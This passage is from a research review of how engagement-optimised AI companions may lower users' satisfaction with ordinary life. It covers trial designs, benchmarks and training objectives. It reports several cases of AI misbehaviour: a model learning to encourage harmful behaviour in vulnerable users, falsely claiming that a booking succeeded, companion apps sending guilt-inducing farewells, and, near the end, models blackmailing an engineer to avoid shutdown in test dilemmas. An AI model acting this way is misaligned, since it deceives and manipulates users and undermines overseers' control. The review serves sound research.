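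Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. This suggests that warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the errors. But the researchers did not train on users' approval, so their experiment shows what can happen once a model is warm, but not why companies make models that way.

Three experiments together suggest how training on user approval could make people less satisfied with other people. Training on users' heart reactions made an assistant bubblier, and training for warmth made models agree with more false beliefs. In the three-week trial described earlier, people who used an agreeable AI became slightly less satisfied with other people than those who used a neutral one. However, each experiment used different models and measures, and none tested the whole sequence from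 training to its effect on users' satisfaction with other people.

Training on approval could also seriously harm a few users while most notice nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another AI system. In one setting, the users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some gave a thumbs up when it encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. When only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving the rest sensible advice.

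The change barely showed up on common tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, the model did better on such tests but remained about as harmful to the vulnerable users. In another setting, a model learned to tell users it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. Filtering out harmful conversations during training stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

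Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and designed them to reward harmful advice. Their results therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how many real people are like them. They expect some to be, partly because people often rate a reply before its bad effects appear, as in the two-reply example.

Kirk and colleagues also found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose in models across the industry from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the models' replies to 100 test messages on a scale from 0 to 10, and the scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The true rate is probably between 0.69 and 1.20. Training on approval could explain this, especially since the appeal of a warm AI is greatest at first and fades over four weeks, so early ratings make warmth look better than it is. But companies may also have chosen friendlier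 personalities on purpose, and we can't tell which from the trend alone.

### What has happened with companion apps

Makers of AI companions and characters have openly aimed for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the makers of the companion app Chai built a reward model from users' behaviour and used it to discard the chatbot's less engaging replies before anyone saw them. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. The underlying model was primitive by today's standards, so a company could evidently increase engagement without a very capable chatbot.

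Nie and colleagues report more recent results from Meta. They describe eight versions of its AI characters released between August 2024 and April 2025, seven of which increased engagement in week-long trials. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users engaged with them. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the project.

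Nie and colleagues decided against using thumbs up directly as a reward, partly because users often give one at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Rewarding thumbs up would make the model sycophantic, much as training on hearts led Meta's assistant to say goodbye. The researchers relied mainly on trained raters instead and used thumbs up only to help select examples. This removes a crude way of gaming the score, but the raters still judged how engaging a reply was, and measuring engagement more accurately doesn't protect people who are harmed by it.

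A companion app can also try to keep a user from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with six companion apps and then said goodbye, 200 times on each. Five of the apps replied manipulatively 37% of the time on average, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never replied manipulatively.

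The 37% figure covers only conversations in which the user said goodbye, and most conversations don't include a goodbye. In three other sets of conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23%. If users of the five apps do so about as often, about 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

The audit doesn't show where the tactics came from. Training on engagement would encourage them, but a company could also write them into the model's instructions, and a model could learn clingy behaviour from fiction. On some of the apps, users create the characters, and some users want a possessive one. The contrast with Flourish fits a commercial explanation, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in many ways.

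The tactics do keep people talking, at least briefly. In an experiment, people chatted with an AI for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the AI said that it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. In a second experiment, the same line made people more curious but didn't increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing. A minute and a half takes little time away from friends, and neither experiment measured what happens when someone hears such lines every night.

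### Money and what pushes back

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that all three give companies a reason to keep users engaged. But the incentives differ. Advertising revenue grows with each extra hour of use, while a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee costs more to serve the longer they chat. A subscription business mainly needs people to stay subscribed, so it has more reason to encourage attachment than long sessions.

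Users can push back against excess. Meta optimised one version of its chatbot too hard for the reward model's score, and it began to overuse emojis. Use among active users fell by 2.9%, although that version's replies had scored higher than its predecessor's about 71% of the time. Nie and colleagues then limited how far a new version could raise its score, and engagement grew again. Users' dislike of the excess led Meta to optimise more carefully, but still for engagement. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, moderate warmth was both the most appealing and the most likely to create attachment, so a company that stops when users start to complain may settle near the level most likely to create attachment.

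Concern for reputation has a similar weakness as a safeguard. De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to imagine receiving each farewell from a companion app and rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would want to stop using it. The plain farewell scored 46, a companion that begged them not to leave 70, and one that grabbed them by the arm 74. The promise of one more thing scored only 43, even though it had kept people talking longest. Fear of bad publicity would therefore discourage companies from using begging and grabbing, but not the most effective tactic.

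Lawsuits are a stronger deterrent for some harms. Families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users, and Kirk and colleagues note that such cases have led to urgent changes in safeguards. But a lawsuit requires a plaintiff who knows they have been harmed and can say how. A woman who finds dinner with a friend dull compared with her AI companion, and blames the friend, has no reason to sue and may rate the app higher than before.

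## How the harm could be measured

Most studies of AI companions ask whether users are lonely or unhappy. To find out whether a companion makes ordinary life feel worse, researchers need to measure something narrower:

effect = S(exposed) − S(unexposed)

S is how satisfying a person finds an ordinary activity, such as dinner with a friend. S(exposed) is her satisfaction after using the companion, and S(unexposed) is what it would have been if she had never used it. If the woman in the dinner example rates the evening 5 but would otherwise have rated it 6, the effect is −1.

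Nobody can observe the 6 she would have reported without the companion, because she used it. Researchers have to estimate that number from people they randomly assigned not to use one.

S also has to leave out the time she spends with the companion because, under Parducci's theory, a general measure of well-being might rise while S fell.

### A trial with four groups

Suppose researchers randomly divide people into four groups for four weeks. One group spends half an hour every evening with an engaging AI companion, and another spends it with a plain AI system that gives equally useful answers. A third group does something pleasant offline, such as reading a novel, and the last gets no activity. Every week, everyone takes the same walk, eats the same simple meal and talks to a stranger for 15 minutes. These tests continue for another four weeks after the evening sessions end.

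The main comparison is between people who use the engaging AI and people who use the plain one. Both groups spend the same amount of time with the AI and get equally good help, so neither time nor usefulness can explain a difference between them. Kirk and colleagues showed that this is feasible in a trial where participants found the warmer models more engaging but no more helpful.

The novel readers show whether the effect is specific to AI. If a month of good novels makes strangers seem just as dull, the problem is having a treat every evening. The group with no activity shows whether the engaging AI lowers satisfaction or the plain one raises it. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI in their three-week trial, but gave it nothing to do between the first and last surveys. If that group differed from the others, the cause could be AI or just that the others had thought about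 their problems 12 times in three weeks.

They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. That makes sense for a study of sycophancy, because agreeing with the user does the most damage in those cases. Everyday conversations might have a smaller effect, so participants in the new trial should talk about whatever they like.

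The table shows which results would point to each explanation.

| Explanation | Engaging AI group, compared with the plain AI group |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Enjoys talking to the stranger less, even the day after a session, but enjoys the walk as much |
| After-effect of leaving | Enjoys everything less in the hour after a session, but not the next day |
| Attachment | Differs little at first, then enjoys everything less once the companion is gone |
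| Displacement | Enjoys the stranger as much, but sees friends less and has worse evenings with them |

To separate comparison from an after-effect, the researchers would randomly schedule some tests soon after a session and others the next day. To measure displacement, they would let people use their AI as much as they like for the last two weeks, because the engaging AI can't take more time from friends than the plain one does while every session lasts half an hour. Participants would also bring a friend to one of the meals, since neglect could only affect a relationship they already had.

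The stranger, who doesn't know which group anyone is in, rates the conversation too. If the stranger also enjoys it less, the participant may have become worse company.

A study of virtual worlds could show one group a beautiful place and the other a drab place, using the same headset. Both places would cause about the same amount of eye strain and derealisation, so a difference between the groups would more likely come from how attractive the world was.

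### When only the numbers change

The biggest risk of error is that people may change how they use a rating scale without feeling any different. Suppose the woman used to think of a 10 as the best conversation she had ever had with a friend, and gave an ordinary dinner a 7. Now a 10 means her best night with the companion. She laughs as much at dinner as she used to and is as glad she came, but she gives it a 6. This change is called scale recalibration, and it has done her no harm if nothing else has changed.

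Recalibration could explain some or all of the lower satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. The sycophantic AI didn't reduce the time people spent with others, which we would expect if people had only changed how they rated their satisfaction. We would also expect this if they enjoyed company less but had nothing better to do.

Researchers could check for recalibration by having everyone rate the same reference items every week, such as a square of chocolate and a short piece of music. If the engaging group's ratings fall by 1 point for the stranger and 0.3 for the chocolate, relative to the plain group's, then recalibration might account for 0.3 of the 1-point drop. But the chocolate might really taste duller if the companion's after-effects dull everything, or people might recalibrate only their ratings of conversations. A written description of someone else's dinner would be a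 bad reference item, because a raised standard could make that dinner seem worse too, and subtracting the fall in its rating would hide part of the harm.

Behaviour is harder to explain away than ratings. The researchers could tell participants they may leave after 15 minutes and time how long they stay with the stranger, much as Quoidbach and colleagues timed visitors to the Boston church. They could also offer a choice between a second conversation and a small payment. Kirk and colleagues used a similar test, letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. People who took the extra time had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who did not (65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9), so the behaviour and the ratings broadly agreed.

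Behaviour can also mislead. Goodbyes were fairly common even among people with the coldest AI, perhaps because they were curious how it would respond. And someone who leaves the stranger early may have enjoyed the conversation but want to get back to her companion.

Momentary sampling could also help. A phone app asks people at random times what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. People are less likely to make comparisons when asked "Are you bored?" than when asked "How satisfied are you with your social life?", and a yes-or-no answer leaves less room for recalibration than a number. If people are as cheerful with their friends as before but rate their social lives lower at the end of the month, the comparison probably happens when they look back. That could still do harm, because people use such judgements to decide whom to contact next.

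### How many people it would take

A trial that is too small will probably miss a small effect. For a comparison between two groups, the usual formula is:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. If d is 0.2, as it was for satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392.

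| True effect (d) | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 252 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,568 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 6,272 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Researchers also have to allow for dropouts. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of the people assigned to an AI didn't complete all 12 sessions. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit 465 people per group for 392 to finish. If they compare the engaging AI with each of the other three groups, they should also use a stricter threshold for false positives, which raises the number who need to finish from 392 to about 523 per group.

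Testing everyone before the trial starts also reduces the number of participants needed. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier score lowers that number from 392 to about 251.

Finding out who is most at risk requires a much larger trial. To show that the effect is 0.2 larger in lonely people than in others, a trial needs about four times as many participants as it needs to detect an average effect of 0.2. Studies that find no especially vulnerable group are therefore hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether particular kinds of people reacted more strongly to emotional conversations with a warm AI. None of the results remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, but even a trial of 2,026 people could miss modest differences of this kind.

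### Small averages and large harms

A small average effect can hide large losses in a few people, so researchers should also work out how many people are harmed. Suppose we count anyone who scores below 4 out of 7 for satisfaction with their social life as dissatisfied, and an AI companion lowers the average score by 0.19 points, the difference in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. If everyone loses 0.19 points, the share of dissatisfied people rises from about 3.7% to 5.6%. If one person in 20 loses 3.8 points and nobody else changes, the average falls by the same amount, but the share rises to 8.4%.

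The number needed to harm expresses this difference:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share harmed with exposure − share harmed without it)

The number needed to harm is the number of people who would have to use the companion for one more person to be harmed. Here it is about 52 if everyone loses a little and about 21 if a few people lose a lot. Both figures assume that scores follow a bell curve with the spread found in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter because hundreds of millions of people use these systems. Even at 52, about 19,000 more people would be dissatisfied for every million users.

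Researchers could look for concentrated harm without knowing in advance who is vulnerable. If everyone loses 0.19 points, the spread of scores stays at about 0.95. If one person in 20 loses 3.8 points and the others lose nothing, the average loss is the same, but the spread grows to about 1.26. Researchers should therefore report whether scores in the engaging group are more spread out, as well as whether they are lower.

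A number needed to harm also depends on what counts as harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the number was 20 for warm AI, but harm meant that a person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Someone could meet that definition and still enjoy dinner with friends as much as before.

### What benchmarks of AI systems score

Trials take months, and the model they test may be outdated by the time they end. Benchmarks are faster because they test the AI system without users. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship to identify user behaviors, such as naming a chatbot or telling it they love it. They then had language models write 368 messages showing these behaviors and sent them to four AI systems. They used another model to check whether each reply encouraged companionship, for example by flattering the user or claiming feelings, or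 set boundaries, for example by suggesting a friend or a therapist.

All four systems encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Presenting AI as better than people, the behaviour most relevant to comparison, was the rarest of the behaviours that encourage companionship. Each system gave only one reply to each message, so the benchmark can't detect anything that builds up over a conversation. The original study also relied on a single judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) later used INTIMA's categories with three AI judges, and all three gave different answers in only about 1.6% of cases. That suggests the labels are fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that they identify replies that harm people.

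HumaneBench tests whether chatbots protect users' well-being or try to maximise engagement. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that 15 models were given 800 prompts about problems such as unhealthy attachment, and that most became harmful when told to disregard the user's well-being. Most behaved safely by default, according to Rumage's *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (2025). These results are useful for judging how easily a company could turn a model into a harmful companion, but they don't measure how its users are doing now.

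*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines HumaneBench and 25 other benchmarks into 809 measures. One AI system plays a user for up to six turns and pressures the model being tested, and another judges the conversation. On a set of measures about emotional dependence, ten leading models avoided the undesirable behaviour only 35% of the time. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided it 60% of the time.

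In one test that came very close to the subject of comparison, a simulated user who felt that their sister hadn't listened to them pressed Gemini 3.7 Flash on whether it understood them better. It said that it lacked human empathy, but also called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". If a user hears that every night, the AI is regularly making the comparison for them.

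The conversations are stress tests, so the failure rates don't show how often models behave like this in ordinary use. The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83% of the cases that several experts had reviewed, but pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the measure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they measure behaviour that might affect people, not the effects themselves.

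Other benchmarks measure how well AI systems serve as companions. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) scored 28 systems on ten skills, including tolerating uncertainty and gently challenging a user. Its simulated user reveals more only when the system has earned it. Systems built for role-play scored near the bottom, and the most common failure was offering warmth without real support. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which scores the quality of companions' dialogue, acknowledges that it doesn't address dependence in long-term use.

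A high score on this sort of benchmark could even be a warning sign. A companion that challenges people or just listens at the right times is better for them than a flatterer, but it is also harder for a tired friend to match.

### Looking for signs in users' messages

Researchers can also score what users write. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations between 110 adults and Replika or Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. The researchers looked for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide how to feel about something. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 9.8% of users' messages. Signs of harm, such as distress or growing dependency, appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

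Nguyen and colleagues found that overreliance and harm often appeared together, but they identified both in the same transcripts, so they can't show that one predicts the other. Some of the distress had other causes. One man, for example, had just discovered that his wife was unfaithful. AI models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. One of the other two was saying that there is no need to talk to other people, which may be the behaviour most relevant to displacement.

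OpenAI monitors its own users in a similar way, looking for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

The 0.15% figure could be too high or too low. When a problem is this rare, even a good detector may produce more false alarms than real cases, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms. The detector would miss the woman in the dinner example unless she told ChatGPT about her evening, and she might say only that she was glad to be home.

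OpenAI also scores the model's replies. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, according to automated grading, compared with 50% for the previous version. Among other things, OpenAI wants the model to encourage people to spend time with others. Clinicians who rated replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI said it would test future models for emotional reliance before release, but it hasn't shown that users of higher-scoring models enjoy other people's company more.

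No one has shown that any of these measures predicts harm to users. Researchers could test a benchmark by randomly assigning people to different models and checking whether those with lower-scoring models enjoyed ordinary company less. They would need many models, because with only ten, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A simple score may not work even for attachment, because Kirk and colleagues' moderately warm AI created more attachment than their warmest one. A benchmark that penalizes every additional sign of warmth would have rated the moderately warm AI as safer.

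### What companies can find out and outsiders can't

Companies could learn much more from a long-term holdout, in which a random group of users doesn't get a new feature, such as a warmer personality, for several months. Meta's trials of its AI characters lasted a week and measured engagement. A holdout could run for a year, and the company could ask random samples of users with and without the feature how much they enjoyed their last meal with someone. With 10,000 answers from each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.04 standard deviations.

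Even that might not be enough if only a few users are affected. OpenAI and MIT found that emotional conversations with ChatGPT were rare and that, even among heavy users, only a small group had many (MIT Media Lab, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*). If a feature had an effect of 1.0 on 1% of users and none on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.01. The company should therefore survey more of the people who had emotional conversations before the holdout began. Choosing them by their later use would reintroduce selection bias, because the feature might change who has such conversations.

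Holdouts have weaknesses too. People without the warmer version might find a rival app that offers one, which would make the effect look smaller. People who are fond of their chatbot may also be more willing to answer its maker's surveys.

A break from use tests the same idea in people who already have a companion. Everyone agrees to stop for a month. A randomly chosen half stop immediately, and the rest continue for now as the comparison group. If the companion had raised people's standards, those who stop should enjoy ordinary evenings more, though perhaps not in the first few days, when they may miss it. Outside researchers can pay people to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did with AI assistants, but the company that runs the companion can pause accounts, confirm that nobody cheats, and restore the same companion afterwards. The most attached users will probably refuse to take part. Offering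 people different, randomly chosen amounts would show how much money it takes to persuade them, which also measures their attachment.

Outside researchers can run trials with models they set up themselves, as Ibrahim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues did, but they can't randomly change a companion that someone has been talking to for two years. They can also ask users to donate their conversations, but they often get little usable data. Nguyen and colleagues drew on a survey of 303 Replika and Character.AI users, of whom 167 agreed to donate and 130 provided more than screenshots. Only 63 of those 130 histories had usable dates, and half of the 63 covered less than about two and a half hours. A standard that rises over months would be hard to detect in these histories.

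Some of what companies know becomes public only through leaks. In November 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared with it. Faisal (2026) writes in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and that nearly half of those concern relationships and other problems between people. OpenAI's researchers had warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame people's emotions.

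## Training objectives meant to protect the rest of a user's life

A company that can measure how its chatbot affects the rest of a user's life can also try to train the chatbot on those measurements. Researchers have proposed several training objectives that might help, but they designed most of them for shopping assistants or recommender systems, which choose what to show people next. These objectives may not work as well for AI companions.

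If the woman in the dinner example reports a flat week, nobody can be sure the companion caused it, because nobody can observe the week she would have had without it. A companion rewarded for better weeks may learn to improve what she reports without improving her life. It could also earn the reward by being too dull to compete with her friends, or by managing her life for her. And a flat week may come from a change that is good for her, such as realising that her boyfriend never listens.

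### Asking for the rating later

The simplest change is to wait before asking users to rate a reply. If a reply takes a user's side in an argument, she might give it an 8 that night but only a 5 once the argument has spoiled her week. Waiting slows training, though, and developers have to let people act on bad advice to find out how bad it was.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a method that trains a chatbot on judgments made after the consequences of its advice have been simulated. In the main example, a simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. A language model then predicts what happens next, such as whether the new television has the 8K resolution the customer needed. After this prediction, a simulated judge chooses the better of two such conversations, and the chatbot learns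 from those choices. The chatbot's description doesn't change the television, so exaggerating no longer makes the judge more likely to prefer a conversation.

Liang and colleagues trained two chatbots entirely on simulated people, one with hindsight ratings and the other with immediate ratings. They then tested the chatbots on 200 real people, half using each. They scored each decision as 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product.

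| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | Average score for the decision | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. But before they learned what they had bought, they rated it about as highly as the other group rated the second chatbot, so a company that collected only immediate ratings couldn't have told the two apart.

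Hindsight may help much less with AI companions. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but whether a friend is good company is partly a matter of opinion, and a companion can change that opinion. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that ratings given afterwards leave a system especially free to influence people, because only their final view counts. If the companion persuades the woman that her friend is selfish and she drops the friend, she may give that conversation a 9 a week later.

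People also can't use hindsight to judge things they never did. In Liang and colleagues' test, people who bought nothing received no further information. Likewise, if the woman stays home with her companion, she never learns how dinner would have gone. A language model could simulate her week with and without the companion, but an accurate simulation would require knowing how companions affect people, which researchers are still trying to find out.

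Waiting longer before collecting the rating can help or hurt. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes users trust a website less. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that counts a longer period will avoid it. But a longer period also gives the system time to gain from changing people. In another of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses the system 100 points but turns him into a believer, and each later one gains 100. A system that counts three or more steps will therefore convert Bob, though one that counts only the next step won't.

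### Penalising changes in what people want

Developers could instead penalise a system for changing people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen. The model learned to infer users' preferences and to predict, before anyone had used a new recommender, how it would change them.

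They then trained a recommender to choose items that users would value by three equally weighted standards: the user's preferences at that moment, the preferences the user started with, and the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. Picking at random is roughly like having no recommender. The table shows how much value simulated users got from their choices by each standard.

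| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for long-term engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on all three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, so they ended up with items they liked but would have found worthless at the start. The second mostly avoided this but got 30% less engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree. The researchers tested the method only on simulated users, in a setting they had designed so that manipulation would be rewarded.

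The method relies on users' choices rather than their reports, so a companion couldn't improve its score just by talking them into giving better answers. But choices can mislead too, because a woman who stays in out of exhaustion looks the same in the data as one who prefers her companion to her friend. A user might also still prefer dinner with a friend to television but enjoy the dinner less than she used to. The penalty would therefore need to cover her comparison standard as well as her preferences.

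It is also unclear what should replace random recommendations, since having a chatbot that gives random replies is very different from having no chatbot. Data from people without a companion would be better, but what happens naturally isn't always good. If a man would otherwise have become steadily more withdrawn, a companion that helped him make friends would be penalised for changing his preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they don't want systems that just keep people as they are.

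A theoretical 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues suggests that this problem has no neat solution. They compared eight objectives for AI systems serving people whose preferences can change, and found that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. For example, judging everything by a person's starting preferences can trap them in their earlier wishes. In one hypothetical case, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

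One cautious objective lets a system act only if every version of the person that could result would consider its actions at least as good as having no system. For the woman, those versions might include one who is devoted to the companion and one who has dropped her friends. This rule would prevent a lot of harm, but it would also give a veto to the version of her who is content with a boyfriend who never listens. In several of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only system that passes does nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic because people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

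### Removing the reward for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) aim for a system that has nothing to gain from changing people at all, rather than trying to decide which changes are good. They apply this to any part of the world that is "delicate", meaning easy to manipulate and hard to set a goal for, such as a person's political beliefs.

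In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path would earn it 10 points and the long path 1 point, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Their agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing the person then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path.

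A developer could treat the woman's friendships in the same way. Suppose the companion earns 7 points tonight for belittling her friend, plus 4 points from later sessions because she now goes out less. A fair reply earns 8 points tonight and nothing extra. Ordinary training favours belittling the friend, by 11 points to 8. A path-specific objective calculates the later reward as if her friendships were unaffected. This removes the 4 points, so the fair reply scores higher, 8 to 7.

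However, if disparaging the friend earned 9 points tonight, it would still score highest, and the friendship would suffer just as much. A path-specific objective removes the reward for causing harm but doesn't penalise harm that happens as a side effect. That is a serious weakness here, because the companion might raise her comparison standard without manipulating her, simply by being good company. The method would probably do more to reduce clingy farewells, if the developer treated the user's guilt and curiosity as delicate.

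Farquhar and colleagues saw harmful side effects in a simulated recommender system. Their objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, and it didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

The agent in the ice-cream example also takes the short path if the person happens to fall into the river. A companion trained this way could similarly take advantage of a user who had already lost her friends. Its training would also give it no incentive to help her make new friends, because it isn't rewarded for good changes either.

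To calculate the reward, developers also need a baseline, which is how each later session would have gone if the companion had not affected her friendships. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't measure this beyond a single step, so developers would have to rely on simulations and assumptions.

### A penalty for making ordinary life worse

Ordinary life could also be part of the objective itself. The following formula is only an illustration:

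R = u − λ·max(0, B − L)

R is the companion's reward, and u is how much the user values a session. L is their later satisfaction with ordinary life, and B is an estimate of what L would have been without the companion. The weight λ determines how much the reward is reduced when L falls below B. If L is at least B, there is no penalty.

Suppose B is 6. A flattering companion gives the woman sessions worth 8, but her satisfaction with ordinary life falls to 4. A more balanced one gives her sessions worth 7 and leaves her satisfaction at 6.

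| λ | R for the flattering companion | R for the balanced companion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |

The balanced companion scores higher whenever λ is above 0.5. In practice, λ might have to be much higher. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, the sycophantic AI left people 0.19 points less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral one. If the sycophantic AI's sessions were worth 1 point more to users, λ would have to be above 5.3 for the neutral AI to score higher. A weight that high could be reasonable, because a session may last half an hour while ordinary life takes up the rest of the week.

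Errors in B can change which companion wins. If the company estimates B from people who already use companions, it might get 5 instead of 6, because their standards may have risen. That halves the flattering companion's penalty, and with λ at 1 the two companions tie.

A randomly chosen group without the companion would give a better estimate of users' lives without it, but only on average. Suppose the average week in that group is worth 6, but a widower's weeks would be worth 3 with or without the companion. The companion is then penalized 3λ for him however well it treats him. If the company counts only current users, the companion could raise its average score by boring him until he stops using it.

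The companion could also manipulate L. If it persuades the woman before each survey that her week was lovely, L may rise from 4 to 6 and remove the penalty, even though the week felt no different. Asking her friends or observing what she does would make this harder. But the companion could also talk her out of visiting her difficult mother, which might raise L by making her week feel better. The formula would reward that too, whether or not she later regretted it.

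The formula limits this kind of steering by giving no reward for raising L above B. Without that limit, λB would be the same for every companion, so developers could choose between companions without estimating B. They need the estimate only to stop the companion from getting more and more reward by managing her life.

Dullness is less of a problem. A dull companion whose sessions are worth 3 and which leaves her satisfaction at 6 has an R of 3, so the balanced companion scores higher for any value of λ. The dull one could score highest only if every enjoyable companion made ordinary life worse and λ were high.

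Good changes are harder to handle. If the woman leaves the boyfriend who never listens, L might be 4 the next week and 7 a year later. A company that measured L only after a week would teach the companion to keep her in the relationship.

Averaging L over thousands of users would smooth out bad weeks and differences between people like the widower. But it would give the company only one score for each version of the companion. The company could use that score to choose between finished versions, but not to identify which of the model's replies did the harm.

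### Teaching principles and character

Developers can also write principles for a model, such as caring about users' long-term interests as well as their present wishes, and train it on documents about these principles and example replies that follow them. This method doesn't require B or reports from users during training. The main question is whether the model will also behave well in situations the examples don't cover.

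Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic calls its statement of principles for its model Claude a constitution. The researchers tested models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI system could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

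| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Advice to users about the users' own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on advice worked even though the examples looked nothing like the test. To reach about 1%, it needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as training on dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on the similar dilemmas improved the test results but did little to improve behaviour elsewhere.

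By analogy, training a companion on hundreds of scripted goodbyes might stop it from begging users to stay but not from criticizing the users' friends. Training it to explain why a tired friend is still worth seeing might have a broader effect. This is a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't test companionship.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems also helped, cutting the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

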